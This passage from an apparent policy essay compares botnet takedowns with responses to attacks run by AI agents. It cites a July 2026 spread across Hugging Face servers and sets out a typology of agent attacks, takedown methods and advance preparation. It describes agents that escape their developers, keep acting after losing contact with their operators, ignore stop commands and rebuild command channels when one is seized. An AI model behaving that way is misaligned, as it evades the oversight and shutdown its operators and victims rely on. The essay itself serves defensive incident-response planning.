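In July 2026, a court that heard only from Hugging Face might likewise have ordered the seizure of the Modal customer's application without learning that its owner was innocent.

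### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The most obvious difference between botnet takedowns and agent attacks is speed. The team that took down GameOver Zeus spent more than a year preparing, and even TrickBot's court order came six days before the takedown's announcement. In July 2026, agents went from one compromised worker (a machine that processes jobs) to several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A takedown that took as long to prepare as GameOver Zeus's would have started long after the attack ended.

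But much of the preparation for a botnet takedown is needed because the controller is hidden and hostile. Analysts have to work out how the botnet operates without its designer's help, and everyone involved has to keep the plan secret. An AI agent's operator may be a well-known company that wants to stop the attack as much as the victim does. In that case, responders need a phone number that someone at the company will answer, and secrecy would get in the way.

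The second difference is that an agent can keep acting after it loses contact with the person who set its task, because it chooses its own next action. Most infected computers in a botnet do little new once their controller stops sending instructions.

The third concerns the points that responders can seize. A developer's service is an even better control point than a botnet's server, because every request to the model passes through it and the developer is usually willing to act. With an open-weight model, whether there is a central point to seize depends on how the attacker arranges the machines. If one rented machine runs the model and sends its traffic through hijacked computers, seizing that machine, like seizing a botnet's control server, stops the attack until the attacker sets up another. If many machines each run their own copy and need nothing from the others, there is no central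 point to seize. Leading open-weight models still need powerful hardware, so attackers using ordinary hijacked computers are more likely to choose the first arrangement, but smaller models make the second more practical.

| | Operator | Best control point | Likely use of a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Hidden and hostile | Control servers and domain names | Main remedy |
| (a) Developer's own agent | Known once identified, usually willing | The developer's machines and model | Rarely needed |
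| (b) Customer's agent | Often hidden and hostile | The developer's service | To remove tools and access left elsewhere |
| (c) Hijacked agent | Known and usually willing | The operator's machines | To remove planted instructions at many hosts |
| (d) Agent on an open-weight model | Often hidden and hostile | The machine running the model, if there is only one | Main remedy if several hosts are involved |

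Kind (d) is the most like a botnet. The attacker is usually hidden, no developer can help, and the machines may belong to several hosts or to people who don't know their machines are infected. An attacker who loses one set of machines still has the model, just as Emotet's operators still had their skills and contacts. A security researcher who had helped with the GameOver Zeus takedown said there was "nothing stopping them from recreating the botnet from scratch", according to eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*. That applies even more to a model that anyone can download again.

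Kind (b) is the second closest to a botnet. The espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 had a hostile controller, but it also depended on a central service that could refuse the controller's requests. Kinds (a) and (c) resemble a botnet mainly in their effects. A developer whose own agents escaped would do more harm by treating them as a botnet and waiting for a perfectly co-ordinated takedown than by stopping them immediately.

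### Which takedown methods would work on an agent

Redirecting traffic could work against the simpler programs that an agent leaves behind. The program on Hugging Face's servers in July behaved much like a bot, fetching its commands from a public dataset. A host that finds such a channel could take it over instead of deleting it. The program would receive no more commands, and the host could see which other machines were requesting them. The agent would probably notice and build another channel, so the host would need to tell the victims at once.

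A stop command like Coreflood's could also work on those programs if they don't check who sent it. It is much less reliable against the agent itself, which may ignore it.

Acting on the same day is harder to apply here, because the attack continues while everyone prepares. The FBI could accept that delay with GameOver Zeus because cutting off one infected computer would have changed little. A hospital whose records are being stolen can't wait for three hosts to agree on a time. The first host should act alone, even if this alerts the attacker, and then help plan a joint shutdown of the remaining copies. If an attacker runs agents against many victims for weeks, as in the espionage campaign, there is time for a conventional takedown.

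### What responders can prepare in advance

Most of the slow work in past takedowns did not depend on the particular botnet. In March 2009 ICANN had to reach more than 100 country registries using whatever contact details it had, and afterwards it began to identify a security contact at each one. Hosts and AI developers could compile a similar list of contacts now, made up of people who can answer at night.

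Lawyers could also draft court papers in advance. The TrickBot order let Microsoft block attempts to rent more servers, but the company still had to get further court orders when the criminals activated new servers. An order against an attacker's agents should therefore include a quick way to add new copies of the agents. It should also have a short time limit and a quick way for a wrongly affected customer to object. Hosts that agreed to the plan beforehand would be less likely to contest whether the order binds them.

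The responders should also test whether their own systems can handle a takedown. Microsoft did not intend to harm No-IP's customers, but they lost service when Microsoft's servers stopped responding. A rehearsal with a harmless agent running at three hosts would show how long it takes to find every copy and stop them all at the same time. A plan that takes three days would have been too slow to help Hugging Face in July.
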